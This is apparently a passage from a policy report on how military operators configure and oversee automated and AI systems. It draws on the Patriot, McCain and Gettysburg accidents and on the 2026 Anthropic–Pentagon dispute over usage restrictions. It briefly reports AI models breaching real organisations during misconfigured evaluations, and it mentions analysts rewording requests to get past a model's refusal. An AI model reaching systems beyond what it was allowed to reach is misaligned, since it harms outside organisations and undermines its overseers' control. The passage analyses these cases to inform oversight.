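A unit can often test a change before relying on it. It could run the old and new alert thresholds side by side for a day, act only on the old one, and review the alerts on which they differ. For a language model, it could keep 200 past questions with staff-checked answers and rerun the questions after any change to the standing instructions. This would catch a change that fixes one kind of answer and spoils another, though it will not reveal every fault.

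The system should record changes automatically, because tired people forget to. A useful record gives the time, the old and new settings, the model version, who made the change and why. It should accompany the results, so that the officer at the division sees the threshold next to the number of alerts. Staff should be able to restore the last approved settings in one step, and should have practised doing so. Probasco and colleagues want units to routinely log the use and effectiveness of decision-support systems and share performance figures with data scientists and testers. They also recommend that units appoint an officer to report AI incidents, much as safety officers report accidents, and that the military keep a central collection of those reports.

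If commanders use records mainly to assign blame, an operator who expects punishment for an unusual setting will either never change anything or find a way to avoid the log. Commanders would be wise to treat an honest, recorded mistake more leniently than an unrecorded change, whatever the result.

American policy on retesting is uneven. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which Scharre (2023) has published with notes, requires verification and realistic testing of weapons with autonomous functions. But as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*, it does not cover AI that analyses intelligence or recommends targets. A staff could therefore change which vehicles appear as possible targets without triggering the directive's testing rules, even though the change might affect who dies. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within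 90 days and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends that the definition of an autonomous weapon cover the chain of software that leads to a strike. That would close much of the gap, but if every change of threshold then needed a formal test, units would lose the freedom to adapt. Testers could do most of that work in advance by approving ranges within which units could change the settings.

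Somebody also has to read the records of settings changes. If eight of ten units loosen the same threshold in one month, a central team should suspect that the model has become worse at finding launchers, perhaps because the enemy has repainted them. No local setting will fully fix that, and the developer needs the units' pictures of launchers the model missed to retrain it.

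## What operators need to understand

Approved ranges and a quick way to restore old settings protect a unit from some of its mistakes, but someone in the unit still has to choose a setting and notice when it is wrong. That person doesn't need to know how a developer trained the model. People can drive safely without understanding combustion if they know which pedal is the brake, how the car behaves on ice, whether the handbrake is on, and what letting air out of the tyres does.

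Operators of a military system need to know what the system does, where it fails, what state it is in and what a change will do. Using it teaches them some of these things much better than others.

| Part of technical understanding | A question that tests it | How well ordinary use teaches it |
|---|---|---|
| What the system does | Has an analyst checked the vehicle in the yellow box, or has a model only scored it? | Well, for functions people use often |
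| Where it fails | Which launchers does the detector miss? | Well for false alerts, badly for misses and rare faults |
| What state it is in | Which model and threshold are running, and is the video live? | Only if the display shows it or a colleague passes it on |
| What a change will do | Which safeguards do we lose in backup mode? | Badly, unless people can try the change safely |

People learn best from experience when they do something often and soon find out whether it worked. An analyst who dismisses 50 false alerts a day will quickly learn what causes them. The same analyst may have used an emergency mode only once before needing it in an emergency. For some kinds of advice, feedback never comes. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that advises leaders on whether to go to war. Leaders can't learn from its mistakes in the usual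 way, because nobody can know what would have happened if they had decided differently.

Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them from the Army Research Laboratory, apply a framework for meaningful human control to command and control. The framework requires people to understand how a system works in its surroundings and to be able to monitor its reliability. Pressing a button in response to a computer's indication, without real awareness of the situation, does not count as control. The framework does not separately list the ability to foresee what a change will do, which is a serious gap for systems that operators can reconfigure. In two of the three accidents below, someone changed a setting for a good reason but did not foresee the effect.

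### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system with two main modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the fullest account used here. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the Army's efforts after the shootdowns to keep Patriot operators vigilant. In the first shootdown, the system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the rules allowed the unit to fire in self-defence. Commanders then wanted a second check before any further shot, so they had units put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could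 not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

This precaution changed the effect of a routine order. Electromagnetic interference later produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the units to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the units were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile there, the interceptor's own seeker found the F-18 instead.

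The director surely knew what a ready launcher was. According to Hawley, he either did not know that the units were in automatic mode or forgot, under pressure, what his order would cause. He therefore lacked knowledge of the system's state, or of what a change would do in that state. Using Patriot every day would not necessarily have taught him either, because the combination of automatic mode and standby launchers was new.

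Patriot's design made the mistake easy. Engineers had adapted the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where it was unlikely to hit anything else. Patriot worked lower, among friendly aircraft, and its automatic mode gave operators few chances to intervene. Early studies by Hawley and others suggested that the mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, and when the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance against using the mode. The Army changed its mind after using the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

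As reliance on the automatic mode grew after 1991, the Army gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. Anecdotal reports had described near misses in the 1991 war, and similar incidents occurred in later tests. So the Army as a whole had relevant experience, but little of it reached the crews.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He is not a neutral witness, since he had warned the Army about the automatic mode in a 1992 paper, which it ignored. But his account of the order and the modes explains the second shootdown better than one officer's slow reaction does, because the launcher would have fired regardless.

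*Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software and military accidents, traces the trouble to Patriot's development. It quotes Hawley on an early interface that failed his user tests: "An insect could land on it even and change the settings." He recalled that the Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money. The article argues that contractors and procurement officials usually hear from operators only at the end of development, when it is too late to change a basic design. That may well be true of Patriot, but a better interface alone would not have shown the director how his order would combine with the units' mode.

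### USS John S. McCain

On 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of a tanker in the Singapore Strait. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured. The crew believed they had lost the ability to steer, but steering control was available throughout, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's summary of its investigation, *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019).

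The ship had a new touchscreen system for steering and speed, built by Northrop Grumman and meant to let fewer sailors run the bridge. An investigation by Miller, Rose and colleagues for the news organisation ProPublica describes how the captain, Alfredo Sanchez, came to distrust it. The system issued 63 alerts that August, most of them about steering and most quickly fixed. Sanchez and two other captains he had discussed it with thought its automated functions were too complex for crowded waters. He often ran it in backup manual mode, and did so that morning after another false alarm.

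In normal mode, sailors at both stations had to confirm a transfer of steering from one to the other. In backup mode, sailors at one station could take control on their own. The designers allowed this because sailors elsewhere would need to steer at once if an attack destroyed the bridge. But it also meant that one wrong touch on an intact bridge could transfer steering without anyone else's agreement.

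About 45 minutes later, Sanchez saw that his helmsman was struggling to both steer and control the speed. He ordered the helmsman to keep steering and a second sailor, at the next station, to take over the speed. During the transfer, control of the steering also moved to the second station. Investigators concluded from the system's logs that somebody had caused this by mistake, though all three sailors involved denied it. The helmsman turned his wheel, nothing happened, and he called out that he had lost steering.

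A small box with green text on each sailor's screen showed which station had control, but neither sailor noticed it. The transfer had also separated the controls for the two propeller shafts, so when an officer ordered the ship to slow, the second sailor slowed only the left shaft. The right shaft kept turning at its old speed and swung the ship further left.

The crew could still have regained steering at the helm by pressing a red button there, which took control back from anywhere else on the ship. Many of them believed it sent control to the rear of the ship. The NTSB concluded, in findings reproduced by the boating magazine PassageMaker, that pressing the button when the helmsman first thought he had lost steering would probably have prevented the collision. Sailors at the rear station eventually took control, but their rudder setting was already 33 degrees left, which made the turn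 sharper, according to Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*. The ships collided three minutes and 19 seconds after the helmsman's call.

The crew lacked all four kinds of understanding at some point that morning. They were wrong about what the red button did, they did not know which station was steering, and the captain did not know what backup mode had removed. The failures he knew about were false alarms, which he had seen often. He had never seen an accidental transfer of steering, so his experience led him to accept that larger danger in order to avoid the smaller one.

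Even so, Sanchez was right about part of the problem. After the accident, the Navy told every destroyer with the system to divide steering and speed between two sailors, as he had done. But the NTSB recommended that, except in an emergency, ships use the computer-assisted modes he avoided. A captain with 19 years' service had made one good change and one bad one within an hour, and he couldn't have told them apart from anything on the bridge.

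Training was poor. The chief petty officer responsible for teaching the system had himself received between 30 minutes and an hour of instruction. The second sailor had come from a cruiser with a very different console. A separate report, quoted in Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision*, says that such differences "were not compensated for". The manual on board was three years out of date, and the Navy's instructions did not explain some of the manoeuvres.

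The NTSB gave the main cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which had led to poor training and procedures. It also found that the design made the crew's errors more likely. ProPublica's *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls* goes further and questions whether any amount of training could have been adequate. That is probably too strong, since ten minutes of training on what the red button did might have prevented the collision. But the design still required the crew to know this and to remember it in the dark with a tanker approaching.

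The Navy nevertheless put much of the blame on the crew. It charged Sanchez with homicide, then dropped the charge, and he pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. The chief petty officer pleaded guilty to the same offense, partly for failing to learn the system properly. The Navy had barely taught him the system and did not fully understand it either, so his punishment is an uncomfortable precedent for giving operators more authority over software.

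### USS Gettysburg

Unlike the McCain's crew, who distrusted their equipment, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg trusted theirs too much. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, local time, Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18 fighters returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Its crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship missiles launched by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement then attacking ships there. The cruiser's first missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another jet.

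Two systems should have helped to prevent this. Link 16 is a network over which ships and aircraft share their positions, and Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) sends a signal to an aircraft and checks for the right reply. Both had been failing for weeks, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Link 16 had also been down for about three hours that evening. The Navy's investigators attributed the error partly to an "expectation and false belief" that the systems were working.

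The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that several of the crew told investigators that IFF failed often. But the people on watch, who had to decide, did not know that it was not working at the time.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose 18 returning jets and two missiles approach a ship. If IFF gets a reply from 99 per cent of friendly aircraft, then on average 0.18 jets and two missiles will fail to reply, so an object that does not reply has about a 92 per cent chance of being a missile. If IFF gets a reply from only half of them, nine jets and two missiles will fail to reply, and the chance falls to about 18 per cent. A crew that knows IFF is faulty therefore has good reason to wait, but the screen looks the same in both cases, so a crew that believes IFF is working has good reason to fire.

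The real crew had other evidence, such as the aircraft's courses and the carrier's landing schedule. Investigators found that the captain's decision was wrong given everything available to him, and called it "neither reasonable nor prudent", as Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports. The published report is heavily redacted, so outsiders cannot check how the investigators weighed his error against everyone else's.

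There were many other errors. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group, although it was responsible for the group's air defence. Its crew had no part in planning that day's attack on the Houthis and believed all friendly aircraft had landed. After the first report that the cruiser was firing, the group's watch officer gave no order to stop for almost five minutes. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote that he had failed to assess the risk that had built up from faulty equipment and inexperience.

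Some of the faults affected other ships too. A Navy officer told The War Zone that the IFF problem existed "across the board", and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the Aegis combat system that such ships carry. A single crew can notice that its own IFF is unreliable, but only someone with reports from many ships can see that the software is at fault. The crew did not need to know the cause to hold its fire, but it did need a reliable way to tell the next watch that IFF was down.

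Passing on a system's state to the next watch will be harder with AI. A technician can check whether an IFF set gets replies. A detector can display its threshold and model version, but it may have no reliable way to measure whether today's images resemble those its developers tested it on. On the first morning of snow, a watch could hand over a detector with every indicator normal even though it had never been tested on images of snow.

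### Does knowing about AI help?

Knowing more about AI may not always lead people to use it better. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from an AI system or a human. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew the most.

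If soldiers behave the same way, a one-day introduction to AI could turn sceptical staff officers into overconfident ones. But the participants were members of the public, not operators, and nobody's career or life depended on their answers. The study also measured what people already knew about AI instead of teaching some of them, so those who knew more may have differed in other ways, such as education. And it measured general knowledge of AI, which a staff officer may have without knowing how a particular system is configured, such as which threshold the night shift set.

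The Air Force's DASH experiments involved airmen but compared the speed and quality of plans, and did not test how the airmen's knowledge of AI affected their reliance on it. In a more useful test, researchers could give one group of trained crews a general course on AI and another a shorter lesson on a particular detector's limits, displays and settings. Both groups would then use the detector, and researchers would make it less accurate halfway through without telling them and record how long they took to notice. The armed forces could run this test in an ordinary exercise.

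Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system reports. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* concludes from a case study of airliners that interfaces contribute to this bias even in pilots, who train for years and have to requalify regularly. Few military staffs will receive as much training on a planning tool.

AI specialists make configuration errors too. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. Anthropic's staff presumably know far more about language models than any corps headquarters does, but they did not know enough about how these particular tests had been set up and what the models could reach from inside them. The Patriot director lacked the same kind of knowledge in 2003, but had much less time to check.

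Specialists may also misjudge how people will use what they build. In February 1991, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia. A timing error in the software grew worse the longer the computer ran. According to *Machine Failing*, technical specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that crews would run the computer for long without restarting it. The crews knew how long they ran the computer, but did not know that this affected its accuracy.

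Operators as well as designers affect how much control people have over a system, and designers can fix less in advance when a system offers more settings. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that brittle and opaque weapons result from earlier design choices, and that the conditions for proper oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field. This is mostly right about Patriot's automatic mode and the McCain's touchscreens. But operators ordered the Patriot launchers to standby and chose the McCain's backup mode after the systems had entered service, and both choices changed how much control people had.

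### Training and qualification

Training is the usual remedy, and the accidents are reasonable evidence that more of it would have helped. The NTSB recommended requiring helmsmen to demonstrate every function of the steering system, including transferring control between all stations. This is better than requiring a set number of classroom hours, because a sailor who thinks the red button does the opposite of what it does will fail the test. In autumn 2018 the Navy began requiring captains to certify that their crews could transfer control between stations. After the Gettysburg shootdown, the Navy started 15 training initiatives. The Army now teaches Patriot crews to question how the system has classified an object, although Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had not made the courses much longer.

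Training also has to match the version people will use. The Naval Safety Command compares the problem to changing between editions of Windows. A sailor qualified on one configuration may not be safe on another, and upgrades do not always come with new training. Retraining takes a lot of time when software changes every few months. If each of Maven's 50,000 users took an eight-hour course, the total would be 400,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for 200 people. A two-hour refresher would add 100,000 hours after each major update, which is practical for a few important updates but not for minor ones such as menu changes.

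It is hard to train people to stay alert when almost nothing happens. When the commander of the Army's air-defence centre asked for help after the 2003 shootdowns, he described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". After 35 years, Hawley thinks people are very bad at watching an automated system for long periods and then stepping in at the right moment, and he doubts that anyone knows what adequate training for this would be. If he is right, a longer course will help crews understand the system but may do little to keep them attentive through a long shift.

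Madison and colleagues describe an existing Army practice called the "back brief", in which subordinates explain to their commander how they plan to carry out an order, so that both can find misunderstandings early. A crew could do the same for its equipment at the start of each watch, with the operator saying which mode the system is in, what is broken and what will happen if a likely order arrives. If anyone in the Patriot battalion had asked what would happen when they brought the launchers to ready, the answer might have saved the F-18's pilot. The exercise takes a few minutes, but it relies on someone thinking of the right question.

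### Specialists and visiting engineers

Not everyone in a unit has to understand a system well if someone who does is close by. The McCain was supposed to have a technician with special training to maintain the steering system, but the Navy had waived the requirement because it was short of staff. The ship's second in command said its technicians usually dealt with faults by restarting the system.

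A specialist might not have prevented the collision. Navy technicians who came aboard in January 2017 could not reproduce the faults, and told the captain that the potential for such failures was inherent in the system. A resident specialist could have warned him about backup mode only if someone had explained that mode to the specialist. The value of a resident specialist therefore depends partly on what the developer documents.

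Müller and colleagues make a broader argument for "integrators", who connect the developers of an AI system with its users and need to know both thoroughly. They argue that when something goes wrong, people tend to blame either the design or the user and overlook the work of fitting one to the other. Their example is from 1942, when American codebreakers learned that Midway was the next target partly because the Japanese navy kept reusing its codeword for it. They argue that better-instructed users would have varied the codewords. Dhahran is a good example of what happens without an integrator, although the article is about decisions to go to war and does not measure the effect of integrators.

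The main difficulty is that qualified people are scarce and easy to lose. In an essay published by Mendoza College of Business, three veterans with experience in military analysis call for uniformed AI experts who know how systems work and fail, and who can adjust the algorithms when necessary. They complain that the services send a shrinking number of operationally experienced officers to study the subject, and that companies are keen to hire the officers who study it. A Navy career program for operations analysts began in 2011 and had effectively ended by 2019. The veterans want such careers to offer a path to the rank of general or admiral, and expect them to fail otherwise. They have an interest in promoting their own profession, but the Defense Science Board found much the same problem in 1987. The Navy also had 18,000 unfilled posts at sea in December 2025, so creating new posts would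 not guarantee that anyone filled them.

Armed forces can instead borrow the developer's engineers, as XVIII Airborne Corps did with Maven. An engineer who had spent a week with a Patriot battery in 1991 would probably have noticed that nobody switched the computer off. *Machine Failing* argues that developing software in short cycles with operators reduces the risk of accidents. It cites software from Kessel Run, an Air Force software organisation, that was used in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul.

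This help may be far away when a unit needs it. The McCain hit the tanker while sailing to Singapore, where Sanchez expected programmers to give the system a full check. A war would make such visits harder, and civilian engineers may be unable or unwilling to go where the fighting is. The supplier's engineers also have an interest in describing a fault as a training problem or recommending an upgrade that their company sells.

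Dependence on contractors can also grow without anyone choosing it. If an engineer quickly fixes every problem, the staff have little reason to learn how, and after two years the unit may be unable to operate without the engineer. Such ties can last a long time. The Navy concluded that Northrop Grumman's touchscreens were too complex, but still chose the company to install the improved version. That may have been sensible, since the company knew the system best, but for the same reason a customer with little knowledge of its own has few alternatives. Units could limit this dependence by having engineers record each fix in words that the staff can follow, and by working without the engineers for a few days in each exercise.

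### Simpler controls and narrower permissions

It is often better to change the system so that people have less to understand. In a Navy survey about bridge equipment after the McCain collision, crews overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls to touchscreens, according to USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019). Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who was in charge of acquiring the ships, admitted that the controls had become "overly complex". He also said that no particular Navy specification covered bridge design, so shipbuilders had a large say in it.

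People often prefer what they grew up with, so a survey alone would be weak evidence, but the NTSB had independent reasons to favor physical throttles. Task & Purpose reports that the NTSB found they make it easier to tell whether both propellers are turning at the same speed, and that sailors can feel them as well as see them. Two levers in different positions would have given the McCain's crew a good chance of noticing that only one shaft had slowed. They would not have shown who had control of the steering, so the change deals with only one of that morning's errors.

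Crews could tell that the throttles were hard to use without understanding the software, but the Navy asked them only after ten people had died. It planned to install the first simpler controls in summer 2020 and expected to take about seven years to fit them to new destroyers and 32 existing ones. Meanwhile, crews would still need training on the old controls, and those who moved between ships would need training on both.

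Designers can go wrong if they simplify a system by hiding things. A planning tool with one large button is easy to use, but its staff may not know which data it left out. The physical throttles simplify the bridge by making the state of the engines easier to see. Showing a detector's threshold beside its alerts would do the same for analysts, and rarely used settings could go on a separate screen. CSET advises keeping designs consistent and telling existing users clearly when something differs from what they know, which takes little work if developers do it from the start.

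Permissions can also reduce what operators need to know. If a ship normally has to stay in a computer-assisted mode, it does not depend on every captain understanding backup mode. Crews still have to practise for emergencies, however, because the NTSB rightly kept an exception for them.

The Patriot case shows how much a broad restriction can weaken a defence. After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, forbade them to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This reduced the risk to friendly aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask permission, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. No more ballistic missiles came, which Hawley attributes to luck.

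A more precise restriction would have let units keep defending themselves against missiles while preventing the combination of settings that killed the F-18's pilot. For example, the system could have refused to return a launcher to ready in automatic mode until a second person confirmed that the launcher would immediately fire at any current target. But someone had to understand that combination to forbid it, and in 2003 the people who understood it best did not choose the settings.

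## Limits that operators cannot change

A fixed limit is a limit that a system's operators cannot change. If a detector arrives with its threshold at 0.9 and analysts may set it to 0.85 or higher, 0.85 is a fixed limit and 0.9 is a default, which applies only until an operator chooses something else. The requirement that a second person confirm before a Patriot launcher returns to ready has to be a fixed limit, because it protects nobody if a tired crew can switch it off.

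A limit can be fixed for one person and not for another. A captain may be able to lift a restriction that binds the crew, and a fleet commander one that binds the captain. Orders and contracts also depend on people obeying them, which a lock does not. Captains who switched off the Mark 14 torpedo's magnetic exploder at sea were breaking a rule, but nothing in the torpedo stopped them.

Several groups have some claim to set fixed limits. Political leaders can decide which uses of force are acceptable, since voters can remove them. Lawyers can tell a commander what the law forbids, but have no special authority to add prohibitions. Safety engineers know the conditions in which a system has worked and can say where it should not be used. A supplier knows how it trained its model and can refuse to sell it for some purposes, but it is not elected.

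### Locks on nuclear weapons

Civilians and weapons designers put locks on American nuclear weapons partly to restrain the military's own operators. A nuclear weapon should always work when the President orders its use and never work otherwise. These aims conflict because any device that blocks an unauthorised detonation can also fail and block an authorised one.

In 1960 members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured NATO bases in Europe with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. They were alarmed to find allied aircraft carrying American bombs guarded by little more than an American sentry. Agnew and engineers at Sandia, another weapons laboratory, promoted a lock that would keep a weapon from detonating until somebody entered a code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered such locks, known as permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons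 assigned to NATO.

Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers and land-based missiles, resisted similar controls on its own weapons. A Soviet missile could reach the United States in about half an hour, and the command feared that its crews would still be waiting for a code when the warheads arrived, or that the attack would kill the people who held the code.

Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman missile launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, later claimed that Strategic Air Command had set the Minuteman codes to eight zeros. The Air Force has denied ever using such a code, and outsiders cannot easily check either account. The claim caused a stir because a lock does not stop anyone who works there if every crew knows the code is all zeros. An eight-digit code chosen at random has 100 million possible values, so an intruder with ten guesses would have one chance in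 ten million.

If Blair was right, this is strong evidence against letting users control a safety device, but there is a good case against it even if he was wrong. Strategic Air Command knew more than anyone about how a launch would go, which was a reason to give it control. But its crews would have to cope with any delay, while an unauthorised launch would harm everyone. People who bear most of a device's burdens and get few of its benefits will tend to set it too loosely, however expert and honest they are. And if the lock exists partly to restrain the crews, giving them control of the code lets them change a limit that was meant to be fixed.

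Operators still needed to be heard, because their worry that the code-holders might be killed identified a real weakness in the design. But someone other than the operators had to hold the code and check that the lock was working. Most safety devices pose less of a problem. A ship's crew, for example, is the group most likely to be harmed by bad steering controls, so it has good reason to set them carefully and is more likely to lack knowledge than motive.

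### Anthropic's two restrictions

In 2026 a supplier's limits caused a much more public dispute. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While those restrictions were in force, the Pentagon granted the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

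That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked for a contract that permitted "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both dangerous and essential.

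Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. On 4 March Emil Michael, who was negotiating for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on their latest draft.

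Anthropic gave different kinds of reasons for its two restrictions. It said that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might do. This is a technical claim about safety that testers can check and that may stop being true as models improve. Anthropic also said that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, which is mainly a political argument. Knowing how a model works gives a company no special authority to decide how closely the government may watch its citizens, although the company may still decline to help.

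Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Michael's memo justifying the designation said that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and that it wanted a role in approving operational decisions. He later said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a restriction. If so, he had good reason to object, because a commander cannot wait for a company to grant an exception during an operation. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

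Thayer (2026) makes a better argument for the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (AFPI is the America First Policy Institute, a think tank). He argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a system that a mission depends on. This can be true even if the supplier never interferes, because staff who are unsure what a tool will do have to plan to work without it.

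Anthropic had less control than Michael's memo suggested. The company gave the court unrebutted evidence that it could not reach, alter or shut down a model once the model was running on the Pentagon's systems, and could not see what users asked it. Any new version had to pass tests by cloud companies and the Pentagon. The two restrictions existed only in the contract. If a military staff had used Claude for a forbidden purpose, Anthropic would probably not have known.

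Anthropic and the Pentagon were also closer on autonomous weapons than their language suggested. CBS News reports that on 30 April Hegseth told a Senate committee that AI would not make lethal battlefield decisions, though he would not say directly whether that would always be so. He was describing a default that he could change whenever he liked, while Anthropic wanted a limit that the Pentagon could not change by itself.

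### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts, which reached opposite results because the two laws define a supply-chain risk differently.

| | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit), 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A military procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
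| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is a hostile motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No, it acted over a contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion upheld, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic and had no real basis for thinking the company would sabotage its model. She also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Nobody disputed this, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the switch. The ruling therefore limited how the government could punish a company for keeping its restrictions, but did not require the government to accept them.

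The majority in Washington saw a simpler cause, the failure of contract talks. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces part of the opinion, in which Judge Gregory Katsas points out that the Pentagon took no action against Anthropic through years of public advocacy and acted only when the talks failed. This is a fair reading of the dates, though Michael's memo also cited the company's hostility in the press as part of the risk.

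The law upheld in Washington covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic had done so, whatever its motive, by training Claude not to perform certain tasks. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, since it appears in the statute alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary instead of the threats Congress had described.

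The majority's evidence about Claude's behaviour was thin. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the court cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and Anthropic's claim that a possible operation would break its terms. If these are the incidents that Lin examined, the first involved the commercial version of Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic resolved it. In the second, Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection. But the appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, and judges rarely overrule a defence secretary on national security. In April the court had refused to suspend the designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military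 AI during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The ruling could affect other suppliers. The National Law Review article warns that the government could now treat ordinary commercial features as risks, including a supplier's ability to send updates or cut off a customer who does not pay. Developers generally train their models to refuse some requests, and the government conceded in California that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The majority's reasoning would probably allow a defence secretary to exclude most of Claude's competitors too.

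*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small sample. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the exclusion applies to Pentagon contracts for now, while a permanent injunction still blocks the other designation.

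Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude "for sort of war activities", which leaves room for other uses. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces the interview. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Anthropic's newer Mythos model in the spring.

### The government's authority and the operators'

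Both sides talked about control of military operations, but hardly anyone proposed giving operators more of it. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, as saying that operational control belongs to the Commander-in-Chief and the department, not to a technology company. Under that arrangement, a corps commander could still have no say over which model the corps uses.

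Operators had little power whichever side won. Units could not lift the two restrictions in Anthropic's terms, and after the designation they could not keep Claude, even if their staff had built procedures around it. An "any lawful use" clause gives the government more freedom, but operators gain only what their superiors choose to pass on. For example, a headquarters can accept the clause and still forbid every unit below it to use the model for targeting.

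Contractual and trained limits also affect operators differently. An analyst may never have read the contract, and it would probably not stop them from typing a forbidden request. But if the analyst asks a model to summarise a captured document about nerve agents and the model declines because of its training, the analyst cannot get the summary from it unless a rewording works. The refusal might also come from a filter that the Pentagon added or from a mistake, and the analyst may be unable to tell which. A supplier that accepts every lawful use in its contract can therefore still supply a model that refuses some lawful requests.

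### What other suppliers accepted

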